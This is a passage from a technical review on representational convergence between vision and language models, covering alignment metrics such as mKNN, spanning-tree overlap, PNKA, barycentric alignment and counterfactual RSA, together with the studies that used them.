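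The formula doesn't guarantee this pattern. Wu and Khosla built an artificial example in which two models arranged the inputs identically within each group but placed the groups differently. The score was 1.00 for the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.14 overall.

However, the figure of 0.10 probably understates the agreement between near sentences. The simple version keeps a pair if it is close in either model, and this selection lowers the correlation. If the two models were unrelated and the neighbourhoods very small, about half of the selected pairs would be close in the first model and at any distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. Any selected pair that was distant in one model would be close in the other, so the correlation would be about −0.6 instead of zero. This effect disappears as k grows, which may explain some of the rise from 0.10 to 0.53.

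The graded version avoids this problem. Its weight is the product of one factor for each model, so distances that are unrelated before weighting remain unrelated afterwards. Wu and Khosla still found weaker agreement about near pairs with this version, so that finding is more secure than their estimate of the size of the gap.

Sentences that are close together in a model aren't necessarily close in meaning. Ordinary RSA averaged 0.50 within groups of 50 generated sentences that all expressed the same proposition, and 0.48 across sentences from different groups. Weak agreement about nearest neighbours therefore doesn't imply weak agreement about every fine distinction in language. Wu and Khosla also altered sentences in controlled ways to find out which features of language the agreement depends on.

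### Shared links and shared distances

You et al. object that earlier comparisons between mKNN and CKA changed two things at once: how much of the set the measure covers and whether it takes distances into account. If mKNN rises with capability and calibrated CKA doesn't, either difference could be the reason. They used four measures so that they could change one thing at a time.

| Part of the set | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and at what distance |
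|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | mKNN | mKNN weighted by how well distances match |
| Whole set | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by how well distances match |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. A tree of n inputs has n − 1 links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of these links that two models have in common, whatever their lengths.

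In each model, the six animals from the earlier example lie on a line, so the tree links each animal to the next. In model A, the links are cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–crab, crab–jellyfish and jellyfish–squid. In model B, they are squid–cat, cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–jellyfish and jellyfish–crab. Three of the five links are the same, so the overlap is 0.6.

You and colleagues calculated these measures for the 204 vision–language pairs that Gröger and colleagues had used, with the same calibration. Spanning-tree overlap generally rose with model size, as mKNN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole set.

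They then required distances to match as well. After dividing each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model, they gave each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where the two d's are the link's lengths in the two models. The weight is 1 if the lengths are equal, and a smaller τ (tau) makes the requirement stricter. The second column below shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other. The last two columns show how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

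| τ | Weight after a 10% mismatch | mKNN remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks because each mismatch then lowers them more, so the fall alone doesn't show that distances fail to converge. The more useful finding is that the rise with model size also weakened, both for close neighbours and for the whole set. You and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a curved geometry to measure distance, and when they compared video models with language models.

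This is stronger evidence about distances than the near-neighbour CKA test by Gröger and colleagues, because the links stay the same and only the distance requirement changes. The results at moderate values of τ matter most, because at τ = 0.01 even a 1% mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.37, and few researchers would expect separately trained models to match that closely.

The evidence for convergence across the whole set is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of any tree, and they depend only on the closest neighbours. In the animal example, all three shared links join an animal to its nearest neighbour, but the link between the land animals and the sea animals differs between the models.

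Shi and colleagues found the same thing in 136 vision–language pairs. About 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links, close to the 84% to 85% among all links in each tree. Spanning-tree overlap was also only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as mKNN with k = 1, so the two mostly measure the same agreement.

The other 12% of shared links connect separate clusters of neighbours, and they provide the new information about the whole set. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance, which suggests that they have some wider structure in common. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the overlap in these links rises with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, its rank correlation with size was 0.57 (p = 0.23).

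### An order of strictness

Shi and colleagues also offer a general explanation for why these studies reach different conclusions. They order the tests by strictness. One test is stricter than another if any two models that pass the first must also pass the second. Two models with exactly the same distances between inputs must also rank all pairs of inputs by distance in the same order. Models that rank all pairs in the same order must have the same neighbours and, when no distances are tied, the same spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, so two models can pass a neighbour test and fail a distance test. Neither the neighbour test nor the spanning tree test is stricter than the other, because models can agree on either without agreeing on the other.

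The Platonic hypothesis in its ideal form is that models agree on all distances, which is the strictest of these tests. Its main evidence comes from mKNN, one of the least strict.

The vision and language models differ in which pairs of inputs are closer together, and different spacing accounts for almost none of the mismatch. Spacing alone could make models fail the stricter tests. If every distance in one model were the square of the corresponding distance in the other, for example, all neighbours and spanning trees would still match. Shi and colleagues checked for this by fitting curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. They first allowed only a shift and a change of scale, and then any curve that preserves the order of distances. For the median pair of models, the extra freedom explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, or less.

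### A rising trend and a low level

Gröger and colleagues found that models' representations still converge in close neighbourhoods after calibration, but Wu and Khosla found that agreement is weakest there. Neighbourhood size can't explain the difference, because both studies used small neighbourhoods, ten of 1,024 inputs (about 1%) in one and 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) in the other.

The findings are compatible because Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes with capability, while Wu and Khosla measured how high it is within pairs of models. Wu and Khosla make this distinction in their paper. Suppose agreement between two weak models is 0.05 for near inputs and 0.50 overall, and agreement between two strong models is 0.10 for near inputs and 0.50 overall. Agreement about near inputs has doubled while overall agreement hasn't changed, so all the convergence is local. But local agreement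 is only a fifth as high as overall agreement. Another difference is that Wu and Khosla compared language models with each other, while Gröger and colleagues mainly compared vision models with language models.

Researchers still disagree about whether the structure of the whole set converges. You et al. infer from spanning trees that it does, while Gröger et al. limit convergence to close neighbourhoods. Shi et al. found problems in both arguments, which favours leaving the question open. It is also uncertain whether there is any convergence in very fine neighbourhoods. Koepke et al. found none with ten neighbours among a million, but they compared vision models with language models, and no comparable test exists for two language models.

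### Newer language models

The original trend may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on 1,024 picture–caption pairs with 55 language models, including newer ones. They fitted a straight line relating test performance to alignment with DINOv2 for the models in the 2024 study. They then used that line to predict the alignment of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest older model, on at least one test.

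On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, the R² of the old line's predictions ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the newer models' own average, so the line did worse than that average. The newer models' alignment appeared to level off. Later training to follow instructions or reason didn't cause this, because the line also failed for newer models without such training.

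The result depends on how capability is measured. R² was 0.30 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.49 on a measure of how well models predict Wikipedia text, so the old trend partly continued. Koepke and colleagues put more weight on the reasoning and knowledge tests because recent models already score close to the maximum on the other two. But text prediction is closer than those tests to the measure Huh and colleagues used for their main result.

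A negative R² means that the old line no longer fits, which could happen even if alignment were still rising slowly. The vision models were also all versions of DINOv2. If a fixed vision model limits alignment, the score would eventually stop rising as language models improve, even if stronger vision and language models were still converging. Koepke and colleagues saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they left testing what happens when both kinds of model improve together to future work.

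## Studies that score agreement input by input

Researchers have studied which inputs models agree about by sorting inputs into groups and by scoring single inputs, either for a pair of models or for a pool of them. They have found that agreement varies widely between inputs, and that very different vision models tend to disagree about the same pictures.

### High- and low-agreement sets

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) split a fixed collection of inputs into a high-agreement set, which a group of models represented similarly, and a low-agreement set, which the models represented differently. They compared the models with human brain responses to the same inputs. According to Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, the models differed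 most from the brain on the inputs where they differed most from one another.

One would expect this pattern if brains and models share some structure and each model departs from it in its own way. On inputs where the departures are large, the models' representations differ widely from one another and from the brain's.

The method's weakness, as Saha and colleagues point out, is that an input's label depends on the other inputs in the collection. If a collection has one photograph of a tractor and every other picture shows a kitchen utensil, almost any two models will place the tractor far from everything else, and it will count as a high-agreement picture. If the other pictures all show farm machinery, the models have to agree on much finer distinctions, and the same photograph may land in the low-agreement set. The method also sorts inputs into two sets without scoring each one, so it can't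 rank the inputs within a set.

### Comparing one row at a time

A year earlier, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, had proposed a score for each input, called pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA). It starts from CKA's two tables of inner products, K and L. Row i of a table describes how input i relates to the whole collection. CKA compares the entire tables, while PNKA compares only row i of one table with row i of the other:

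$$\mathrm{PNKA}(X,Y,i)=\frac{\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j L_{ij}^2}}.$$

PNKA takes an input's row of inner products from each model and scores the input by the cosine of the angle between the two rows. If a picture's inner products with three others are 4, 2 and 0 in one model and 8, 4 and 0 in the other, the rows point the same way and the score is 1. If the second model's values are 0, 2 and 4 instead, the score is 0.2. The example leaves out the picture's inner product with itself, which the full formula includes. Like CKA, PNKA ignores rotation and overall scale, and its average over all inputs was close to CKA in the paper's tests.

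Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Earlier work had found CKA above 0.9 between such networks in the last layer before the output, which suggests that they are nearly interchangeable. PNKA was high for most of the 10,000 test pictures, but an average of 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks often put these low-scoring pictures in different classes, and most of the pictures received a wrong label. The networks also shared more nearest neighbours for pictures with higher scores.

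The link between low scores and different labels arises partly because the experiments used the last hidden layer, where a trained classifier tends to group pictures by class. If one network places a picture among the cats and the other places it among the dogs, the picture has different neighbours in each network and will usually get different labels. An earlier layer would give a more independent test, but the experiments covered only the last hidden layer and a few models, which the paper names as its main limitations.

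In another experiment, the researchers altered 10% of the test pictures so that they no longer resembled the training data. The altered pictures had lower agreement scores than the rest. The researchers designed one kind of alteration to fool one of the two networks, so lower agreement was to be expected there, but other kinds lowered the scores too.

Scores for single inputs can also correct a conclusion drawn from an average. Other researchers had modified GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, to weaken gender stereotypes, and two of the modified versions did much better than the original on a standard test. Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare each word's position before and after the change. Words with gender in their definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", had moved most. Stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse", which the modifications were supposed to change,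 had moved less. Kolling and colleagues then measured how far each word's vector pointed along the direction from "she" to "he". They found that the two versions had mainly strengthened the gender information in words like "waitress", which improved the test result by making these words easier to tell apart from stereotyped ones.

A PNKA score also depends on the rest of the collection, because each row covers all the inputs. This effect can be strong. In the opening example, the six animals lie on a line, so their PNKA scores all have the same size and can differ only in sign. The cat, dog, crab and jellyfish score 0.12, and the wolf and squid score −0.12. If we remove the squid, the other five all score 0.98, although none of them has moved in either model. Real representations have many dimensions, so a single outlier usually has less influence, but adding or removing inputs still changes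 every score.

PNKA also compares only two models at a time, so comparing every pair in a pool of 21 models would give each input 210 separate scores.

### Rotating a pool of models into one space

Saha and colleagues deal with both problems by giving all the models a common set of coordinates. Their method extends Procrustes alignment from two models to many, and they call it barycentric alignment, because a barycentre is an average position. It has six steps:

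1. Give every model the same training inputs and record the vectors. Pad the shorter vectors with zeros until all models have the same width.
2. Average the models' tables of vectors, entry by entry, to get a template.
3. Rotate or reflect each model's cloud of points to fit the template as closely as possible.
4. Average the rotated tables to get a new template and return to step 3. Stop when the template hardly changes.
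5. Keep each model's total rotation and apply it to new inputs that played no part in the fitting.
6. For each new input, calculate the cosine between every two models' rotated vectors and average the results.

For N models, the score of input j is therefore

$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos\big(y'_{pj},\,y'_{qj}\big),$$

where y′ is a rotated vector and p and q run over the models. Because the fitting only rotates and reflects, it can't produce agreement by stretching or squeezing a model's points. It may settle on a template that is good but not the best possible.

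Three models form three pairs, and a picture's score is the mean of the three cosines. A picture with cosines of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 scores 0.85. If another picture's cosines are 0.60 between models A and B, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.10 between B and C, it scores 0.30. Model C agrees least with the others on the second picture, but the score doesn't show this, because three cosines of 0.30 would give the same result. Averaging each model's cosines with the other two would show it, giving 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C.

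In a large pool, the average also depends heavily on how the models disagree. For example, 21 models might produce vectors for an input that have a cosine of 0.9 when two models agree and 0 when they don't. If one model disagrees with the other 20, the input scores 0.81. If the pool splits into groups of 10 and 11 that agree only among themselves, it scores 0.43. An input could also score 0.43 because all 21 models agree weakly with one another. Researchers need the cosine for each pair to tell whether a low score reflects one unusual model, a split or general disagreement.

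### How well the common space fits

For vision models, Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 pictures from ImageNet and scored another 5,000. Their largest pool held 21 models, all trained on labelled pictures, from the 2012 network AlexNet to recent transformers. To check the fit, they took each picture's vector in one model and found the nearest vector in another. The two vectors belonged to the same picture between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% expected by chance.

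This is strong evidence that the models' arrangements correspond, but it doesn't mean they are nearly identical. For the nearest vector to be the right one, one model's vector for a picture only has to be closer to the other model's vector for that picture than to its vectors for the other 4,999. Within the common space, the average correlation between matching coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53. Closely related models fit better. In a pool of five ResNets, the nearest vector belonged to the right picture about 99% of the time.

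For 12 language models and 300 test sentences, the nearest vector belonged to the right sentence between 55% and 97% of the time, compared with 0.33% by chance. The figures for vision and language aren't directly comparable, because finding a match among 300 sentences is easier than among 5,000 pictures.

Once the rotations are fixed, an input's score doesn't depend on which other inputs are being scored, which removes the weakness of the two earlier methods. But the score does depend on the inputs used to fit the rotations, as two checks by Saha and colleagues show. When they fitted the rotations only on pictures of birds, the scores of new bird pictures were highly correlated with those from fitting on all categories. When they fitted on everything except birds, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The same happened with the broader category of animals. They conclude that the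 method isn't reliable for inputs very unlike those used in the fitting.

The fitting can only match directions along which the training inputs vary. If no training picture shows feathers, the fitting has no data to determine how to rotate a direction that represents feathers, so two models that represent feathers in the same way may still end up with different vectors for a bird. A low score can therefore mean either that the models represent the input differently or that the fitting missed features that matter for it.

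This is a particular concern for the language results. The full collection has 1,500 sentences, of which at most 1,200 were used for fitting, while the largest models in the pool produce vectors of 5,120 numbers. The rotations are therefore undetermined along thousands of directions. A sentence about an everyday scene probably resembles many of the training sentences, but a biomedical sentence may depend more on directions that the fitting never matched. This could explain some of the low scores for unusual sentences. Researchers could test this by adding many technical sentences to the training set and checking whether the scores of new technical sentences rise.

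### Different vision models disagree about the same pictures

Saha and colleagues' most important finding for vision is that the scores hardly depend on which models are in the pool. They scored the same pictures with pools of convolutional networks (which scan a picture with small filters), transformers, models trained with and without labels, large models, small models and random mixtures, and the scores were highly correlated across pools. So if ResNets differ from one another in how they represent a picture, transformers usually do too.

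The pattern comes from training. Scores from networks with random weights were largely uncorrelated with those from trained networks, so neither the pictures nor the network designs can explain the pattern on their own.

The similarity between pools could still come from similar training data. The pools differ in design, size and training method, but nearly all the models probably learned from ImageNet. If ImageNet contains few pictures of a certain kind, all the models may represent such pictures poorly, each in its own way. Comparing pools trained on separate picture collections would help show whether the similarity comes from the training data or from a general property of the pictures.

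The paper lists ResNets, VGG networks and ConvNeXts in its pool of large models, but the fit results it reports for that pool cover only seven transformers and are identical to those for the pool of transformers trained with labels. This may just be a copying error, but it makes the comparison between large and small models less reliable than the one between convolutional networks and transformers.

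Scores from different pools of language models were also positively correlated, but the correlations varied more. They were moderate between pools with very different designs and higher between pools of similar composition or size. Scores from untrained language models had a weak positive correlation with those from trained ones. Saha and colleagues suggest that some of the pattern exists before training, perhaps because of how the models divide text into tokens.

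### Typical pictures and cluttered ones

The pictures with the highest scores are clear examples of their category, while those with the lowest tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Saha and colleagues tested this impression by measuring how prototypical each picture is, based on the distance between its vector and the average vector of its category. More prototypical pictures had higher scores, and the correlation was strong.

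But part of this correlation may follow from the geometry. For example, suppose a picture's vector is the sum of a category part, which is the same in all the models, and an individual part, which is unrelated from one model to another. If the category part accounts for 80% of the vector's squared length in every model, the cosine between two models is 0.8, and if it accounts for 30%, the cosine is 0.3. The category part accounts for a larger share in pictures close to the category average, so those pictures score higher even though the models have only the category part in common.

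Scores were also higher when more models gave a picture the same label, whether or not the label was correct. Saha and colleagues conclude that the score tracks how difficult a picture is for models. Difficulty doesn't necessarily lower agreement in other settings, since language models can agree more on problems they fail than on problems they solve.

Pictures that are difficult for models aren't necessarily difficult for people. The researchers applied their rotations to THINGS, a collection of over 26,000 pictures of everyday objects with human ratings. They found no significant relationship between the scores and how well people remember a picture, how consistently they name the object, or how easily they recognise it. This seems to conflict with the researchers' impression that the low-scoring ImageNet pictures would be ambiguous to people too, possibly because THINGS consists of high-quality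 pictures of single objects and so may contain few of the cluttered scenes that scored lowest in ImageNet. Finding no significant relationship in such a collection is weak evidence that human and model difficulty are unrelated.

### Predictable sentences and technical ones

The language study used six-word sentences. The highest-scoring ones use common words to describe ordinary actions and places, such as someone sitting in a chair or going into the living room. The lowest-scoring ones include scientific and biomedical statements, sentence fragments, and web text written for search engines.

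Saha and colleagues calculated partial correlations to find out which properties matter. A partial correlation measures how two quantities are related after allowing for others. For example, it can show whether predictable sentences score higher than equally vivid but less predictable ones. The values below are averages over four pools of language models. Log-probability measures how predictable a sentence is to the language model GPT2-XL, and the other properties are human ratings.

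| Property of the sentence | Partial correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.19 |
| Refers to thoughts or beliefs | 0.15 |
| Easy to picture (imageability) | 0.14 |
| Refers to places | 0.09 |
| Common in everyday language | 0.04 |
| Positive or negative in tone | about 0 |
| Emotionally exciting | −0.09 |
| Plausible | −0.13 |

These relationships are small. Log-probability, with a partial correlation of 0.19, accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores that the other properties leave unexplained, and imageability accounts for about 2%. If the calculation used only the 300 test sentences, the margin of error for each correlation would be about 0.11 either way, and the value for places could be due to chance. The paper reports how much the correlations vary between the four pools, but all four pools scored the same sentences, so that variation doesn't show how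 much the results would change with different sentences.

The results are also observational, because the researchers didn't vary a sentence's predictability while keeping its meaning the same. Predictability may therefore be a proxy for something else, such as how many training sentences resemble the sentence. The measure of predictability is also biased, since it comes from GPT2-XL, which belongs to one of the model families the study compares.

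The negative value for plausibility is hard to interpret. The partial correlation compares sentences that are equally predictable and easy to picture but differ in plausibility. Such sentences are unusual, because plausible sentences are usually also predictable and easy to picture. The result doesn't mean that models generally agree more about implausible sentences.

### Matching pictures with captions

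The same method can map representations from vision and language models into a shared space. Saha and colleagues used two versions of DINOv2 and two of OpenLLaMA, none of which was trained on paired images and captions. They fitted the rotations on 800 captioned images from COCO and tested them on 200 others. The score for an image and a caption is the cosine between their vectors in the shared space.

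| Task (200 test pairs) | Common space | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the picture for a caption | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Find the caption for a picture | 41.5% | 58.0% |

Random guessing would score 0.5%. CLIP had far more matched pairs to learn from, and the common space came close to it in only one direction. The 1.5-point difference in the first row is three captions out of 200, far too few to show that either is better. In the second row, CLIP found 33 more of the 200 captions.

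The researchers also compared the scores with experts' ratings of how well captions fit pictures. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if they agree no more than chance. Scores from the common space had a tau of 0.54, and CLIP's had a tau of 0.57.

These results may show more agreement than Huh and colleagues found, with at most 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours in common between a picture and its caption, because the tasks differ. The rotations are fitted to 800 known pairs, whereas neighbour overlap involves no fitting. Picking the right caption from 200 also doesn't require the models to agree on the order of the other 199. Broad agreement about the content of a scene may be enough when few of the 200 pictures are alike. Koepke and colleagues' tests with millions of pairs suggest that the task would become much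 harder in a larger collection.

### Agreement between models and between brains

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to brain scans of four people who had all looked at the same 1,000 photographs, treating each region of each person's visual cortex as a model. For any one region, the nearest vector in another person's data belonged to the right photograph 12% to 26% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

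The same pictures had similar scores in different early visual regions, which respond to simple features such as edges. Scores were also similar among higher regions, which respond to more complex content. The scores from early and higher regions were only weakly related to each other, and neither set was closely related to the scores from pools of artificial models such as ResNets. So the pictures that different people's brains represent alike are mostly not the ones that different models represent alike.

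This does not necessarily contradict Hosseini and colleagues, who found that models diverge from the brain on the inputs where they diverge from one another. Both studies measured agreement between models, but Hosseini and colleagues compared it with agreement between models and brains, while Saha and colleagues compared it with agreement between different people's brains.

Both results can be true. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all models and brains and a private part unrelated to that of any other model or brain. If two models' vectors for a picture have a cosine of m, and two brains' vectors have a cosine of b, the cosine between a model's vector and a brain's is √(mb).

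| Picture | Between models | Between brains | Between model and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Hosseini and colleagues found that the models agree more about picture P than about picture Q, and that they also match the brain more closely on P. But the brains agree equally about both pictures, so agreement between models doesn't predict agreement between brains.

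Research on the dimensions of representations, rather than on single inputs, also links the features models share to brain activity. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions shared by diverse networks match human brain responses best. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that models with more shared dimensions predict activity in the macaque visual cortex more accurately.

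Noise could also partly explain the weak correlation between model pools and brain pools. Brain scans are noisy, and a chance level of 1% implies that each comparison used only about 100 test pictures. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. If random error accounted for 70% of the variation in the brain scores and 10% in the model scores, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.26. The high correlations between neighbouring brain regions don't rule this out, because those regions' scores come from the same people in the same scanning sessions. For example, a lapse in one person's attention during a picture could lower its score in several regions at once.

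## Experiments that change the inputs

Saha and colleagues found a correlation between predictable sentences and agreement, but something else about those sentences could explain it. If researchers edit a sentence and keep everything else in the experiment the same, any change in the score comes from the edit. But few edits change only one thing. For example, replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" reverses the meaning but also changes the words.

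### Altering the sentences that one model reads

Wu and Khosla, who devised neighbourhood-weighted RSA, also devised counterfactual RSA, which measures whether two models still agree when one of them reads altered sentences. Model A reads only the original sentences. Model B reads both the originals and the altered versions, and its table lists the distance from each original to each altered sentence. Writing a and b for the two models' vectors of the originals, and b′ for model B's vectors of the altered sentences,

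$$\mathrm{CF\text{-}RSA}(A,B)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d(a_i,a_j),\,d(b_i,b'_j)\big)\quad\text{over all } i\neq j.$$

The correlation compares ranks. If the edit changes nothing, the formula gives ordinary RSA.

Suppose the originals include "The president advised the doctor" and "The boy kicked the ball", and the edit swaps subject and object. Counterfactual RSA compares the distance between these two sentences in model A with the distance between "The doctor advised the president" and "The boy kicked the ball" in model B. If the swap barely changes model B's representation of the advising sentence, the two distances will match about as well as they did before the swap.

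Wu and Khosla tested 16 language models on four kinds of edit, with 750 pairs of sentences for each. The score barely changed when they swapped the participants in an event, reversed the order of two sentences, or edited the "hierarchical syntax", which turned "which athlete the team had recruited" into "which team the athlete had joined". Changing the negation in a sentence lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. They conclude that agreement depends largely on shared words where the edits made little difference, and also reflects logical meaning where negation is involved.

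### Does the agreement rest on shared words?

Unlike swapping roles or reversing two sentences, the negation edit changes which words appear, replacing "nobody" with "a person". The drop could therefore come from adding or removing a few negative words, whether or not the models represent the logic of the sentence.

A calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose that half the sentences in a collection are negative, and that two identical models both place negative sentences apart from affirmative ones. This split accounts for 30% of the variation in the distances, and topic for the other 70%. The edit makes every negative sentence affirmative and vice versa. Two negative sentences, which are close together in model A, are now compared as a negative and an affirmative sentence in model B. The 30% now lowers the correlation, which falls from 1 to about 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The real score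 fell by a similar proportion.

Wu and Khosla reply that the effect of negation isn't limited to the replaced words, because it is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network. But later layers could also produce this growth by magnifying a simple distinction between sentences with and without a negative word. A better test would keep the same words and move the negation, comparing "The man who is singing is not dancing" with "The man who is not singing is dancing".

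The small effect of role swaps is also hard to interpret. Suppose each swap moved a sentence by the same amount, in a direction unrelated to any other sentence. All the distances in model B's table would grow together, and their order would hardly change. The score would stay the same even if the model clearly distinguished "The president advised the doctor" from its reverse. The distance between a sentence and its own altered version would show that distinction, but counterfactual RSA leaves those distances out.

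Another test makes this explanation less likely. Wu and Khosla fitted a Procrustes rotation between the models on the original sentences, then applied it to the altered ones without refitting. If the vectors moved far in any direction, this score should fall, but role swaps barely changed it. The swaps therefore probably move the vectors only a little compared with the distances between unrelated sentences.

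This may partly result from how the researchers build the vectors. They average the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, and averaging the same word vectors gives the same result in any order. Later layers adjust each token's vector to its context, so the average keeps some information about word order, but it probably reflects which words are present more than their order.

Even so, the agreement may not depend on the words themselves, since both versions of the sentence are about a president, a doctor and advice. Wu and Khosla separated wording from meaning in an experiment with 750 longer sentences. RSA was 0.47 when both models read the originals. When one model read the originals and the other read an altered version, RSA was 0.44 for paraphrases, 0.22 for the same words in random order, and 0.21 for only the content words in random order.

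Most of the agreement survived paraphrasing, but more than half of it disappeared when the words were scrambled, so shared words can't fully explain it. Role swaps also rearrange words, but they leave a well-formed sentence about the same participants. The results would be consistent with models agreeing mostly about the general subject of a well-formed sentence, with who did what adding little to the distances between representations. This interpretation calls for caution because paraphrases usually keep some of the original words, and scrambled text is so unlike ordinary text that a model may represent it unusually for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

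The answer also depends on the layer. The scores above come from each model's second-to-last layer. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases, so agreement there seems to depend on which words a sentence contains and little on their order. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers.

### When both models read the altered text

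A low score for scrambled text may only mean that a model represents scrambled text differently from ordinary text. Two models could still agree if both read the scrambled text, so Wu and Khosla ran a separate experiment in which both models read the same altered text. They started with 750 sentences from public collections. To remove the meaning of words, they replaced the content words with pseudowords, which are invented words with similar lengths and letter patterns, and kept the word order and small words such as "the". To remove sentence structure, they shuffled the content words or pseudowords and dropped everything else.

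| Text that both models read | Word meaning | Sentence structure | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | yes | no | 0.38 |
| Pseudoword sentences | no | yes | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | no | no | 0.31 |

Ordinary sentences scored highest, and replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with a pseudoword left RSA at about 0.48.

Word lists scored 0.38 when both models read them, but only 0.21 when one model read the lists and the other read full sentences. The experiments used different sentences, so this difference is approximate, but it suggests that removing sentence structure changes both models' representations in partly similar ways. Estimates of how much two models agree about unusual text should therefore come from experiments in which both read it.

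Word meaning and sentence structure also seem to have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with nonword lists, word lists score 0.07 higher and pseudoword sentences 0.03 higher, for a total of 0.10, but sentences with only one pseudoword score 0.17 higher. The models may represent the combined meaning of words in especially similar ways.

The score of 0.31 for nonword lists is surprisingly high for lists with neither meaning nor grammar. Length and spelling may explain some of it. Wu and Khosla also used the same pseudoword for every occurrence of a word, so lists based on two sentences about dogs could contain the same invented word, and both models could place those lists close together for that reason alone. Similar surface features may also explain some of the agreement about ordinary sentences. The ranking of the conditions is not fully settled either,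 because the differences between word lists, pseudoword sentences and nonword lists were smaller with another set of stimuli, written by people.

### Sentences with one property in common

Researchers can also hold one property constant across a group of sentences and let the others vary. For each of five properties, Wu and Khosla had a language model write 150 starting sentences, called anchors, and 50 related sentences for each anchor. The two models being compared read the same sentences. RSA was 0.48 among the anchors, which differ in many ways. The table shows the average RSA within the groups.

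| What the sentences in a group share | RSA within groups |
|---|---|
| The task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| The proposition | 0.50 |
| The surrounding context | 0.46 |
| The relationship described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| The grammatical form | 0.33 |

Agreement is not much lower among sentences with the same proposition or context, which suggests that separating broad topics is not the only reason the models agree. Agreement drops clearly only among sentences with the same grammatical form. The models can't agree on those by separating simple sentences from complex ones, so some of the 0.48 agreement among the anchors may come from differences in form.

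The syntax edit provides little evidence about whether models agree on grammatical form, so its small effect may not conflict with this finding. In the example about the team and the athlete, the edit swaps two nouns and replaces a verb but keeps the clause's grammatical form, which makes it closer to a role swap.

Word overlap might also explain the 0.33. The rules for these groups prevented a sentence from reusing any content word from its anchor, so the sentences may share fewer words than those in other groups. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing groups that share a grammatical form but differ in how many words they repeat.

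Using generated sentences adds some uncertainty. One DeepSeek model wrote the groups and paraphrases, and another checked them. The checks rejected roughly 30,000 sentences, more than half of them from the groups with a shared grammatical form, which were the hardest to produce. Wu and Khosla inspected ten randomly chosen examples for each property and found no errors. With so few examples, the true error rate for a property could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). Text from a language model also tends to be predictable, and models agree more about predictable sentences, so the scores might be lower for sentences that people wrote.

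### Pictures unlike the training data

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared pairs of vision models that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. They tested the models on 17 sets of altered or unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs, pictures with inverted colours, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

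In early layers, Procrustes alignment was about as high for the unusual pictures as for ordinary photographs, but in later layers it was lower for the unusual pictures. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to general features such as edges and textures, while later layers depend more on the training task. Early layers also transform a picture relatively little, and even untrained networks align fairly well there, so stable agreement in these layers is weak evidence that the networks learned the same thing.

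In later layers, alignment was higher on the sets where the networks classified more pictures correctly. Solving the task may not be what makes the networks alike, though, because most of the alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. In pairs of small Pythia language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

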